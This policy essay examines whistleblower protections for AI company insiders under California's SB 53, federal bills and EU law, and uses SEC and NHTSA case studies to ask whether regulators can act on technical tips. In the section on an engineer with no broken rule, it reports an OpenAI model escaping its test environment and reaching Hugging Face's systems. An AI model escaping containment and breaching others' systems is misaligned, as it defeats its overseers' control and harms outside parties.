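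California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adds protection for employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model. They may report violations of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the bar for a catastrophic risk is high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few listed ways, including a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

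SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to run an internal channel where these employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for a temporary order in the meantime, and recover attorney's fees.

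The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill by Chuck Grassley and five other senators of both parties, covers far more people. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties, at almost any firm that pays them. They could report three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
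- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

Insiders would need only a reasonable belief in what they report, so they would still be protected if they made an honest mistake. A person who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court, with a jury, if the department had not decided within 180 days. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

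In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version of Grassley's original bill as amendment 6115 to the annual defense authorization bill. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

The Great American AI Act, a broad draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, took a narrower approach. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says the draft would protect employees and contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a serious defect because state laws, including California's, already protect such reports. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix the problem in a later draft.

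The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work, in a long list of fields. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has extended that protection to reports of breaches of the Act. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had opened a reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask the sender questions through a secure inbox. For about eight months, then, insiders could use the tool to report breaches of the AI Act, but the directive protected them only if the report also concerned a field it already covered.

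| Law or bill | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees with duties for critical safety risks | Violations of the act; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Lawsuit, temporary court order, attorney's fees |
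| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the near-identical defense amendment | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; poor responses to substantial and specific dangers; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with power to act | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Violations of federal AI law | Not specified in Trahan's summary | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
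| EU directive with the AI Act | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Employer, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in some cases | Set by national law; the employer must show that the punishment had another cause |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and the EU rules are also in force, but the federal measures were all still proposals when last reported. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues thought Grassley's text had its best chance of a vote in the defense bill, because Congress treats that bill as must-pass. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft for comment in June and introduced its frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to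 Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's risk frameworks, audits and incident reports but does not mention whistleblowers. *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an entry in LegiScan's legislation database, records only a referral to two House committees on the day of introduction. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

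A federal law could also weaken Californians' current protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Retaliation is not on that list, so SB 53's ban on it would probably survive. But one of the two things SB 53 lets employees report is a violation of its own transparency and incident rules. If federal law displaced those rules, the ban would protect fewer reports.

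### An engineer with no broken rule to name

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government.

Suppose such an engineer works in San Francisco on the computing system where a developer tests unreleased models. The engineer thinks a capable model could escape and break into other companies' servers. The engineer's manager has heard the concern, added some monitoring and gone ahead with the tests. As far as the engineer knows, no law specifies how a test environment must be built.

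California's older statute doesn't protect the engineer, who has no violation to report. SB 53 probably covers an engineer whose duties include containing models, but it may not cover one who only keeps the machines running. The act lists a model evading its developer's control as one route to catastrophe, but the engineer also needs reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people could be killed or seriously injured, or that the damage could exceed $1 billion. If the likely result is a break-in that costs other firms $20 million to clean up, SB 53 does not protect the report as a warning of danger. It might still protect it as a report of a violation if the developer has promised in its published safety framework to isolate its tests, since breaking that promise would violate the act.

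Grassley's bill would protect the engineer much better. The job description would not matter, and $20 million of damage to other companies' systems could well count as a substantial danger to public safety or national security. However, the developer could argue that its monitoring was an appropriate response. The engineer might do better with the bill's clause on security lapses. If the same hole would let an outsider reach the model and copy it, that clause would protect the report without proof of wider danger or an inadequate response. The defense amendment should give much the same result. The draft Great American AI Act would not protect the engineer, because there was no violation.

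An engineer in Paris could use the EU whistleblower directive. It covers breaches that have occurred or are very likely to occur, and it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a leaky test environment may itself break the law. The engineer could report it to the AI Office but, to be protected, would need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope. The San Francisco engineer could send the same report, but the directive relies on member states' courts and employment laws, which offer little protection against a dismissal in California.

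Britain's regulators dislike rewards, but since 1998 the country has protected workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if their employer has broken no law. To be protected, an engineer at a London laboratory who reported a break-in at another company would have to explain how it endangers people and not only computers.

LawAI's account of trade secrets adds a complication for the American engineer. To explain why the test environment is unsafe, the engineer must describe how it works, which the developer will regard as a secret. Since 2016, federal law has shielded people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and the engineer does not suspect one. Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a developer could argue that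 the disclosure was unlawful and therefore not protected. A court might well reject that argument, but a cautious lawyer would have to warn the engineer about it.

### Gaps in the leading bill

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Congress should pass Grassley's bill, preferably with a dozen or so changes. They write for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at frontier developers, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank.

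Gitau and colleagues would first delete the phrase that troubled the engineer. The law for federal employees protects disclosures of a substantial and specific danger, and courts have interpreted it for about three decades. Grassley's bill borrows those words but adds the employer's failure "to appropriately respond", which no comparable federal statute includes and the bill does not define. A whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and a company could point to almost any response, however cosmetic. Deleting the phrase has a drawback that Gitau and colleagues do not discuss, which is that it would protect an employee who went to the government about a danger the company was already fixing competently. That may be acceptable, since an outsider can seldom tell in advance whether a repair will work.

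Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As written, the bill would give no federal protection to an employee who told Congress that a developer was breaking SB 53, unless the same conduct also broke federal law or amounted to a poor response to a serious danger.

The bill also leaves a gap in protection for outside testers. Developers often let independent organizations evaluate a model before release, sometimes under an unpaid partnership. A tester may discover that the developer has reported the results selectively or released a model despite a serious warning. The bill would stop the tester's employer from firing them, but it would not stop the developer from ending the partnership, and an evaluation group can do little without access to models. The proposed remedy is to protect anyone who has access to a nonpublic system under a written agreement,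 and to forbid retaliation by any entity that can influence their work.

Equity pay at AI companies complicates the remedy. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The bill provides double back pay but does not specify whether that includes shares, and a California court recently held that stock options are not wages. If only cash counted, doubling it would yield about $480,000 to $625,000 for each year out of work, close to the full annual pay lost. The larger loss is unvested equity from earlier grants, which can be worth several years' salary and may rise sharply in value during a long case. Gitau and colleagues would name equity explicitly in the back-pay clause.

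Many AI employees are foreigners whose visas depend on their employer. If they are dismissed, they may have to leave the country before a court hears their case. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of employment but does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose that employees who make a credible showing of retaliation should receive work authorization and a halt to removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. Unlike most of the bill's remedies, this would help employees before a ruling.

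Several other proposals respond to the same concern with timing. A court could order the company to keep the employee in place during the case. If the company punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise, as California law already does. A rule modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17 would bar companies from imposing agreements that discourage reporting. The bill as written makes such agreements unenforceable against a whistleblower but does not forbid companies to ask for them. OpenAI's exit agreements showed in 2024 how much such agreements can deter reporting. Gitau and colleagues also want fines and criminal penalties for retaliation, on top of what the company pays the whistleblower.

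Gitau and colleagues would protect people who go public with unclassified information after official channels have failed, when those channels are plainly futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. This is the proposal furthest from American practice. The EU directive similarly protects public disclosure when the authorities have not acted within a set period, usually three months, or when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

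LawAI raises a more basic problem, that an insider may not know where to send a report. It recommends a hotline or a designated office, preferably one with experience in handling sensitive information about AI, and suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Grassley's bill permits reports to any regulatory or law enforcement agency and to any member of Congress, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for understanding the reports and acting on them. The engineer could describe the test environment to any of several hundred officials, but few of them would understand the description.

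### The case for narrower coverage

A law that protected every disclosure about an advanced model would be easy to abuse. LawAI gives the example of a company that hires an engineer away from a rival and obtains the rival's model or methods under cover of whistleblowing. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. A public warning that a model can help make a weapon could also be dangerous if it included enough detail for others to reproduce the capability.

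These are mainly arguments for limiting who may receive a report, and the American measures already do so. None protects disclosure to a competitor, and Bullock and Arnold expect that Grassley's bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups either. They think it would probably also exclude fears of highly speculative future harms. That exclusion would be hard to apply, because the most serious warnings about AI concern things that no model has yet done. An engineer who describes a specific flaw in a test environment has a stronger claim to protection than a colleague who believes that the company's whole research program will end badly.

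Secrecy is a weaker justification for limiting which people and subjects a law covers. SB 53 protects only staff with safety duties, and only for reports about catastrophic risks. The argument for these limits is that those employees are the most likely to understand what they see, and officials will have fewer mistaken reports to sort through. Companies also worry that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work will file a safety report first to gain protection. A 90-day presumption of retaliation would make that tactic more attractive, although the company could still win by showing its reasons for the firing.

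LawAI, however, describes a hypothetical company that hides its finding that its model gives excellent guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. It argued that an early version of SB 53 would probably not have protected an employee who reported this, because the bill did not list conventional explosives among the routes to catastrophe. The enacted version does not list them either, but it added protection for reports that a developer has violated the act, which would include some false statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois protects any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. That standard applies to every industry in the state, which weakens the claim that AI companies could not operate under it.

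### What developers promise their own staff

Much of the protection for AI staff comes from their employers' policies. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies.

Anthropic made narrower but more specific promises that month in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the official responsible for the policy, and could report that official's own conduct to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. That promise covers public statements, which neither SB 53 nor Grassley's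 bill protects.

A company's internal policy can cover the engineer's concern without requiring an argument about catastrophic risk, and the people who receive the report can understand it and change the test environment the same day. But the company can also rewrite its policy, and the executives who judge the report may be the ones who approved the tests. SB 53 makes part of what such a policy promises a legal duty for large developers, requiring monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. Anonymity is harder to guarantee, because if only four people understand the flaw and one of them has already complained about it, the company can work out who called the hotline.

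The AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigns for companies to publish such policies and provides some of the help that insiders would otherwise need an award to pay for. It makes grants for legal defense and connects insiders with lawyers, some of whom work for free. Through its Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously question independent technical experts without revealing confidential information. The engineer could use it to find out whether the test environment is as unsafe as it looks before deciding whether to risk a job.

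## The case that tips need expert examiners

Some people would build up examiners' expertise before anything else, because an engineer who reports a leaky test environment needs an official who can understand the report. They accept that insiders know things no examiner would find. But they argue that an agency gains little from more tips if it can't understand them, so tips make good examiners more effective but do not replace them.

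### Recognizing, investigating and proving

A true tip changes something only if staff recognize that it matters, investigate the right thing, and prove what they find. The chance that it succeeds is a product:

q = R × I × P

R is the chance that staff pick out the tip, I is the chance that their investigation then finds the violation, and P is the chance that they can prove it. The insider's chance of an award is usually lower than q, because the agency must also credit the tip.

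Suppose insiders send an agency 100 true and serious tips. If staff have a 20% chance of picking out each tip (R), a 50% chance of then finding the violation and a 50% chance of proving it, they would pick out 20 tips, find 10 violations and prove five. Each tip would have a 5% chance of leading to a proven violation.

| What changes | True tips | R | I | P | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
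| Starting case | 100 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Better recognition alone | 100 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| Much better recognition alone | 100 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| Perfect recognition alone | 100 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Twice the tips, read just as well | 200 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| Twice the tips, read half as well | 200 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Half as much again at every stage | 100 | 30% | 75% | 75% | 17 |

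The chance that staff recognize a tip's importance has the most room to improve here, since the other two chances can at most double. Awards and legal protection mainly add tips. A second hundred tips would help if staff read them as carefully as the first hundred. But if the same staff have half as long for each tip and recognize only 10% instead of 20%, the agency ends up with the same five cases as before.

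An agency can't fix recognition just by lowering its standards. Suppose the 100 good tips arrive among 4,900 worthless ones, and staff pick out 20% of the good tips and 2% of the worthless ones. Investigators then receive 20 good tips and 98 bad ones. If staff lower their standards and pick out 80% of the good tips but also 10% of the bad, investigators receive 80 good tips and 490 bad ones. That is nearly five times as many tips to check, which would probably lower I. The gain in the table requires people who can tell good tips from bad, and the same knowledge helps later, when someone has to ask for the right log and explain it to a judge.

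These figures are invented. Case records are a better guide to where tips fail.

### What the SEC did with the Madoff warnings

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, using some investors' deposits to pay other investors' withdrawals. Clients believed he was using a "split-strike conversion", which means buying a basket of large companies' shares and using options to limit both losses and gains. Harry Markopolos, who worked at a Boston investment firm, concluded that the strategy could not produce the returns Madoff reported. Markopolos sent versions of this analysis to the SEC in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

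After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told senators that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992, counting Markopolos's as one. He said the agency had carried out three examinations and two investigations but had never properly checked for a Ponzi scheme. He found no sign of bribery or of pressure from senior officials.

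Some SEC staff understood the tip, although Markopolos told Congress that the agency probably had nobody "system-wide that could do the maths", according to Risk.net's *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*. The SEC's Boston office understood the complaint and wanted an investigation, as Kotz explained at the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify* (2010). Because Madoff worked in New York, Boston sent the case there. The head of the Boston office emailed the head of the New York office to stress the case's importance, and weeks later Boston checked that someone had taken it on.

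New York's enforcement staff discounted Markopolos's tip almost at once because he was not an insider and had mentioned a bounty, which they took as a sign of greed. Kotz pointed out that the suspicion of greed made little sense. Markopolos had offered two explanations, a Ponzi scheme and the less likely one of front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders). Only front-running could have earned a bounty under the rules of the time, so someone after money would have emphasized it.

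Earlier failed examinations of Madoff made the new tip seem redundant. In a November 2005 email, which the SEC published as an exhibit, Bob Sollazzo told enforcement colleagues that the complaint raised "basically some of the same issues we investigated". But the examiners had looked mainly for front-running.

The investigations then went wrong in much the same way for 14 years. Madoff could forge any record in the firm's own files, so staff needed records from someone else, which they came close to getting several times.

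| Inquiry | Outside source | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The depository that records who holds US shares | Got the depository's records from Madoff instead of from the depository |
| 2004 examination | The brokers' self-regulatory body, NASD | Drafted a letter asking for trading data but never sent it |
| 2005 examination | A financial institution that Madoff said cleared the trades | Asked, learned that the account showed no activity, and did not follow up |
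| 2006 investigation | NASD | Learned that Madoff held no options on a given date and took no further step |
| 2006 investigation | Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

The 2004 team did not send its letter because it expected the reply to take too long to read. The reply would have been very short, since Madoff was hardly trading for clients. Kotz's staff later compared client statements with the depository's records for a few dates and saw the mismatch immediately.

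In sworn testimony in May 2006, Madoff gave the enforcement staff his firm's account number at the depository. He later told Kotz's office, "I thought it was the end game, over", but nobody called the depository. Two days before that testimony, the staff had telephoned an NASD official with questions about options that the official described as extremely basic. The official advised them to do more homework first, and came away thinking that some of Madoff's strategies were "over their heads", according to passages from Kotz's full report reproduced in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

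A lack of expertise may explain only part of this failure. Examiners did not need to understand options to telephone a depository, and Kotz attributed part of the failure to trust in Madoff, a famous man who told junior examiners he was on the shortlist to run the SEC. Supervisors also wanted a certain number of examinations finished each year. Kotz agreed with Senator Richard Shelby that more staff would not have solved the problem, because the agency had already spent years on Madoff doing the wrong things.

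Still, examiners have to know which outside record would settle the question, and what an empty reply from a clearing firm means. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), consultants whom Kotz hired found that both examination teams lacked people able to spot signs of fraud, and that the examiners did not understand how Madoff supposedly executed and settled trades. Private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs and declined to invest. In emails that the SEC found in 2004, employees of one firm reasoned that the options exchanges did not trade enough contracts for Madoff's strategy, and that no private counterparty could plausibly have taken the other side. The SEC had this argument in writing, but it opened an examination into front-running.

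The formula's R was low in New York and its I was close to zero, so extra tips were worth almost nothing. Better awards or stronger protection would also have made little difference with Markopolos, who kept reporting for years without either.

The failed inquiries also did harm. Madoff cited them to hesitant investors as proof of legitimacy. One sophisticated hedge fund professional told Kotz that reading Markopolos's complaint had been reassuring, because they assumed the SEC would have investigated something so detailed and caught any fraud. An agency that investigates a tip it can't understand may leave the public worse off than if it had never received the tip.

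The examinations office accepted all 37 of the consultants' recommendations. Half its staff were to earn an industry certification within three years, and examiners were to check a sample of trades with an independent party. For the enforcement division, Kotz was considering a rule that nobody could drop a tip until someone with experience in its subject had read it.

That rule would also have helped with failures that did not involve mathematics. Between February 2005 and September 2007, enforcement staff received at least sixteen complaints from a man named McLaughlin, who wanted the SEC to hold up a takeover of the company Metromedia. Staff sent the first two to the division's accountants, who did not review them. Nobody analyzed any of the allegations in two and a half years, which the SEC Office of Inspector General blamed on repeated mishandling.

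### A trader and an engineer who got through

Haim Bodek's complaint was at least as technical as Markopolos's. Bodek, the former head of the trading firm Trading Machines, complained to the SEC in 2011 about order types, the instructions that a stock exchange lets traders attach to an order. In January 2015 the SEC (2015) announced that two exchanges formerly owned by Direct Edge would pay $14 million, the SEC's largest penalty against a national securities exchange up to then.

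The disputed order type was called "Hide Not Slide". Suppose, as ThinkAdvisor (2015) did, that the best bid for a stock anywhere is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.01. A trader wants to post a bid of $10.01 on Direct Edge and wait for a seller, without buying the shares offered at that price on Nasdaq. Market rules forbid an exchange to display such a bid, so the exchange can "slide" the order, displaying it at $10.00 and moving it up when the Nasdaq offer disappears. Broadly, a Hide Not Slide order instead waited hidden at $10.01, and could be ahead in the queue when that price became available. Traders at the front of a queue trade first, so anyone who didn't know about the option lost out to those who did.

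The exchanges' official rules described a single sliding process, but the exchanges ran three and did not explain in the rules which had priority. They gave full and accurate information only to some members, including high-frequency trading firms they had consulted on the design. This went on from 2010 until late 2014. The SEC has to approve such rules, and in October 2011 it brought a separate case against the same two exchanges over systems failures, so its staff were dealing with them while the undisclosed order types were in use.

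Hagens Berman, the law firm that represented Bodek, says the complaint prompted the case. The SEC's announcement does not mention Bodek or any tip, which is normal because the agency must protect whistleblowers' identities. The main source for the connection is therefore the firm, which had an interest in claiming credit. The firm also credits Bodek with helping bring about a later $14 million penalty against the New York Stock Exchange and two affiliates, partly over order types.

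The Direct Edge case differed from the Madoff case in who received the complaint. The SEC had reorganized its enforcement division in 2010 and created specialist units, and one of these, the Market Abuse Unit, investigated Direct Edge with the Chicago office. The unit's staff had a trader's explanation to work from and a clear test, which was whether the exchange's system did what its approved rules described. Even so, the settlement came more than three years after the complaint.

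Kim Gwang-ho is an even better example for people who think insiders can make up for what officials don't know. Kim, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, flew to Washington in 2016 with an internal report from the company's quality control team (Posky, 2021, *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*). Kim told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that Hyundai was doing too little about a suspected engine defect that made crashes more likely. The engine, the Theta II, could seize up or catch fire.

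NHTSA already knew part of what had happened. Hyundai had recalled cars with the engine in 2015 but left out those built after April 2012, saying it had fixed the manufacturing problem by then. Its affiliate Kia recalled none, arguing that its engines came from a different assembly line. Eighteen months later the two companies recalled another 1.2 million vehicles, including models they had originally described as unaffected, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Whistleblower paid $24 million for reporting Kia and Hyundai moved too slowly*, which draws on the agency's investigation documents. The agency then opened an inquiry into whether the recalls had come too late.

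In November 2020 Hyundai and Kia settled NHTSA's claims that they had recalled over 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given it inaccurate information about the defects. The penalties totaled $210 million, and the government received $81 million of that, according to the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2021). A year later the agency gave Kim 30% of the money received, or $24.3 million, in its first whistleblower award. Congress had created the award program in 2015, but the agency still had not proposed detailed rules for it, Claims Journal (2021) reported.

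Kim's lawyers, Constantine Cannon, say that NHTSA relied on Kim's information to reach its findings. NHTSA's list of awards records only that the whistleblower provided information related to the violations, but the agency paid the maximum percentage, which it is unlikely to have done for marginal information.

NHTSA routinely investigates vehicle defects. It receives drivers' complaints and manufacturers' recall filings, and a mechanic can take apart a stalled engine. Its staff had to compare what the company knew, and when, with what it had told the government, rather than work out from first principles that the engine was dangerous. Kim's document bore directly on that comparison. Markopolos could offer only an inference from published returns, and officials had to follow it step by step before they saw any reason to act.

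How much expertise an agency needs depends a good deal on the tip. It needs less to evaluate a document in which the firm's own specialists admit the fault than to evaluate an outsider's analysis, which is a reason to recruit insiders. But both successful tips reached agencies that already had specialists, the power to demand records, and a rule to compare the conduct with.

### Faulty models that the staff knew about

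Two cases about investment software are closer to AI, because in each the firm's own people found a fault in a model that outsiders could not inspect.

AXA Rosenberg managed money with a computer model designed by its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg. One part of the model estimated the risks of each investment, and another part, the optimizer, used those estimates to choose a portfolio. According to the SEC's 2011 settlement, some risk figures reached the optimizer as decimals, but it was built to use percentages, so it gave too little weight to risks that affect many stocks at once. The mistake entered the code in 2007. An employee found it in June 2009, but a senior official told colleagues to keep quiet and put off the repair. When clients asked about poor results, the firm blamed market volatility. The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million, which the firm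 repaid along with a $25 million penalty.

The SEC learned of the error from AXA Rosenberg itself, which told the agency's examiners in late March 2010 after hearing that an examination was coming. Several people had known of the error for about nine months, but the public record of the case mentions no whistleblower. The prospect of an examination seems to have prompted the firm to disclose the error before examiners found it, which is good evidence for keeping examiners. The case is weaker evidence about awards, since Congress did not create the SEC's award program until July 2010.

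Two Sigma, a large quantitative hedge fund manager, is a fairer test because the SEC had been paying awards for years. According to the agency's January 2025 settlement, the firm's staff could change trading model settings in a database without adequate controls. Employees recognized the weakness in or before March 2019, but the firm did not deal with it properly until August 2023. By then, one employee had made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models. Some funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others lost about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the losses and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

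The public record does not show how the SEC learned of the Two Sigma problem. It may have learned from a tip, an examination or a disclosure by the firm itself. The lack of any public mention of a tip is only weak evidence against one, because the SEC would have kept a whistleblower's role quiet anyway, as it did with Bodek's. The case does show that a serious weakness could stay in place for more than four years at a firm full of people able to understand it, while large awards were available. Two Sigma had also required departing employees to declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, which the SEC treated as a breach of its rule against impeding whistleblowers.

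### Lawyers as gatekeepers

Private lawyers already do some of the first sorting of tips, which can help an agency short of experts. Most people with a vague suspicion can't find a lawyer willing to work for a share of an award. When a claim is strong, the lawyer organizes the documents and names the likely violation before the claim reaches the agency. Senate Banking Committee records describe Markopolos's later work as an investigator for lawyers who bring fraud cases, so some of the technical expertise has also moved to the private side.

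Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, examined this arrangement in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), using records obtained from the agencies. Beri and Baker quote Platt on how widely officials and academics have praised the SEC and CFTC programs, but Platt's article is a critique. Platt argues that the agencies, which receive far more tips than they can study, have in effect delegated part of their public job to private lawyers who are not accountable to anyone for how they do it. Success is concentrated among specialists who bring many cases, some of them former agency officials. Because the programs are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether these lawyers win because their tips are better or because agency staff know them and read their submissions first.

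Defenders of the programs have reasonable replies. Experienced lawyers should win more often because they turn away weak cases and know what enforcement staff need. Former officials may be good at this work for the same reason that former examiners make good compliance officers. People need a lawyer only if they want to file anonymously, and staff still decide which cases to open. Confidentiality protects whistleblowers, even if it also hides other things. These replies would be more convincing if the agencies published success rates for comparable tips with and without a lawyer, which they could do without naming anyone.

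For a regulator of AI, the lawyers' incentives matter more than their connections. A lawyer who takes a third of any award could expect about $67,000 from the insider in the earlier example, who has a 5% chance of $4 million. If the case takes 80 hours to prepare, that is more than $800 an hour. Few specialists would take the case if the penalty were $2 million instead of $20 million, because the same work would earn about $83 an hour, and a tip about a danger that breaks no rule would earn them nothing.

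Lawyers sort tips by expected payment, which in securities fraud tracks the size of the harm fairly well. It would not track the danger of an AI model that has not yet hurt anyone. A securities lawyer may also be no better than an official at judging whether a flaw in a test environment is serious, and would have to pay an engineer to find out.

### Experts with direct access

People who hold this view would rather put experts where they can see the technology themselves. An examiner who can read a developer's test results, run the model and question its engineers may find a fault that nobody has reported. When a tip arrives, the same examiner is more likely to recognize its importance and already knows which records to ask for.

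AI developers have given outsiders limited access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups assess the company's most advanced models to confirm, or add evidence to, its claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic pledged to go further by giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

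OpenAI announced the first phase on November 16, 2026. Staff from four AI safety and research organizations are to become "embedded assessors" and give the public a clearer view of how the company evaluates and manages risks. The four include METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. All four have the kind of knowledge the SEC's Madoff teams lacked.

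Many AI safety researchers were disappointed and told NPR that the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). NPR also found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access in Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was pleased with the choice of assessors and that OpenAI had acted without being forced to, but thought the company was backing away from the pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz accepted that the pilot might well satisfy the Accord.

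The dispute over access matters beyond the broken promises because someone with an employee's access can look through code and internal discussions for things the company did not think to show, or preferred not to. An assessor with narrower access depends on what the company selects, as the SEC's examiners did in 1992 when they got the depository's records from Madoff himself. OpenAI's assessors understand the technology far better than those examiners understood options. But they work under agreements with the company they assess, and unlike an SEC examiner, they have no legal power to demand records it would rather withhold. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to the access that Altman promised.

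## What the award data and studies show about paid tips

The SEC paid its first award in 2012 and the CFTC in 2014, so both programs now have a record we can use to test the arguments for and against paying insiders. The agencies' counts are recent but hard to interpret. Academic studies are more reliable on narrower questions, but they mostly use older data, often from outside securities law.

### Tips and awards at the SEC

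The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, up about 8% from roughly 25,000 the year before. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to 15,000.

Award money fell over the same period, from $255 million in 2024 to just over $60 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The newest figures, from the SEC's November 2026 report, show 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

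| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few cases account for most of these swings. In August 2024 the SEC awarded $98 million to two people in a single matter. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to someone who had come forward early in an investigation of a company that misled investors about the success of one of its units. Partway through fiscal 2026, Whistleblower Network News counted $88 million in awards. Three people had received nearly 90% of that, in awards of $50 million, $20 million and $7 million, and 14 people had received less than $500,000 each. Without those three awards, the full-year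 average is about $1.3 million, the same as in 2025.

The year had also started badly for claimants, with the SEC denying all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Even so, the year ended with more awards than either of the previous two. Smoak, who strongly supports the program, nevertheless thinks the agency has become stingier with its awards.

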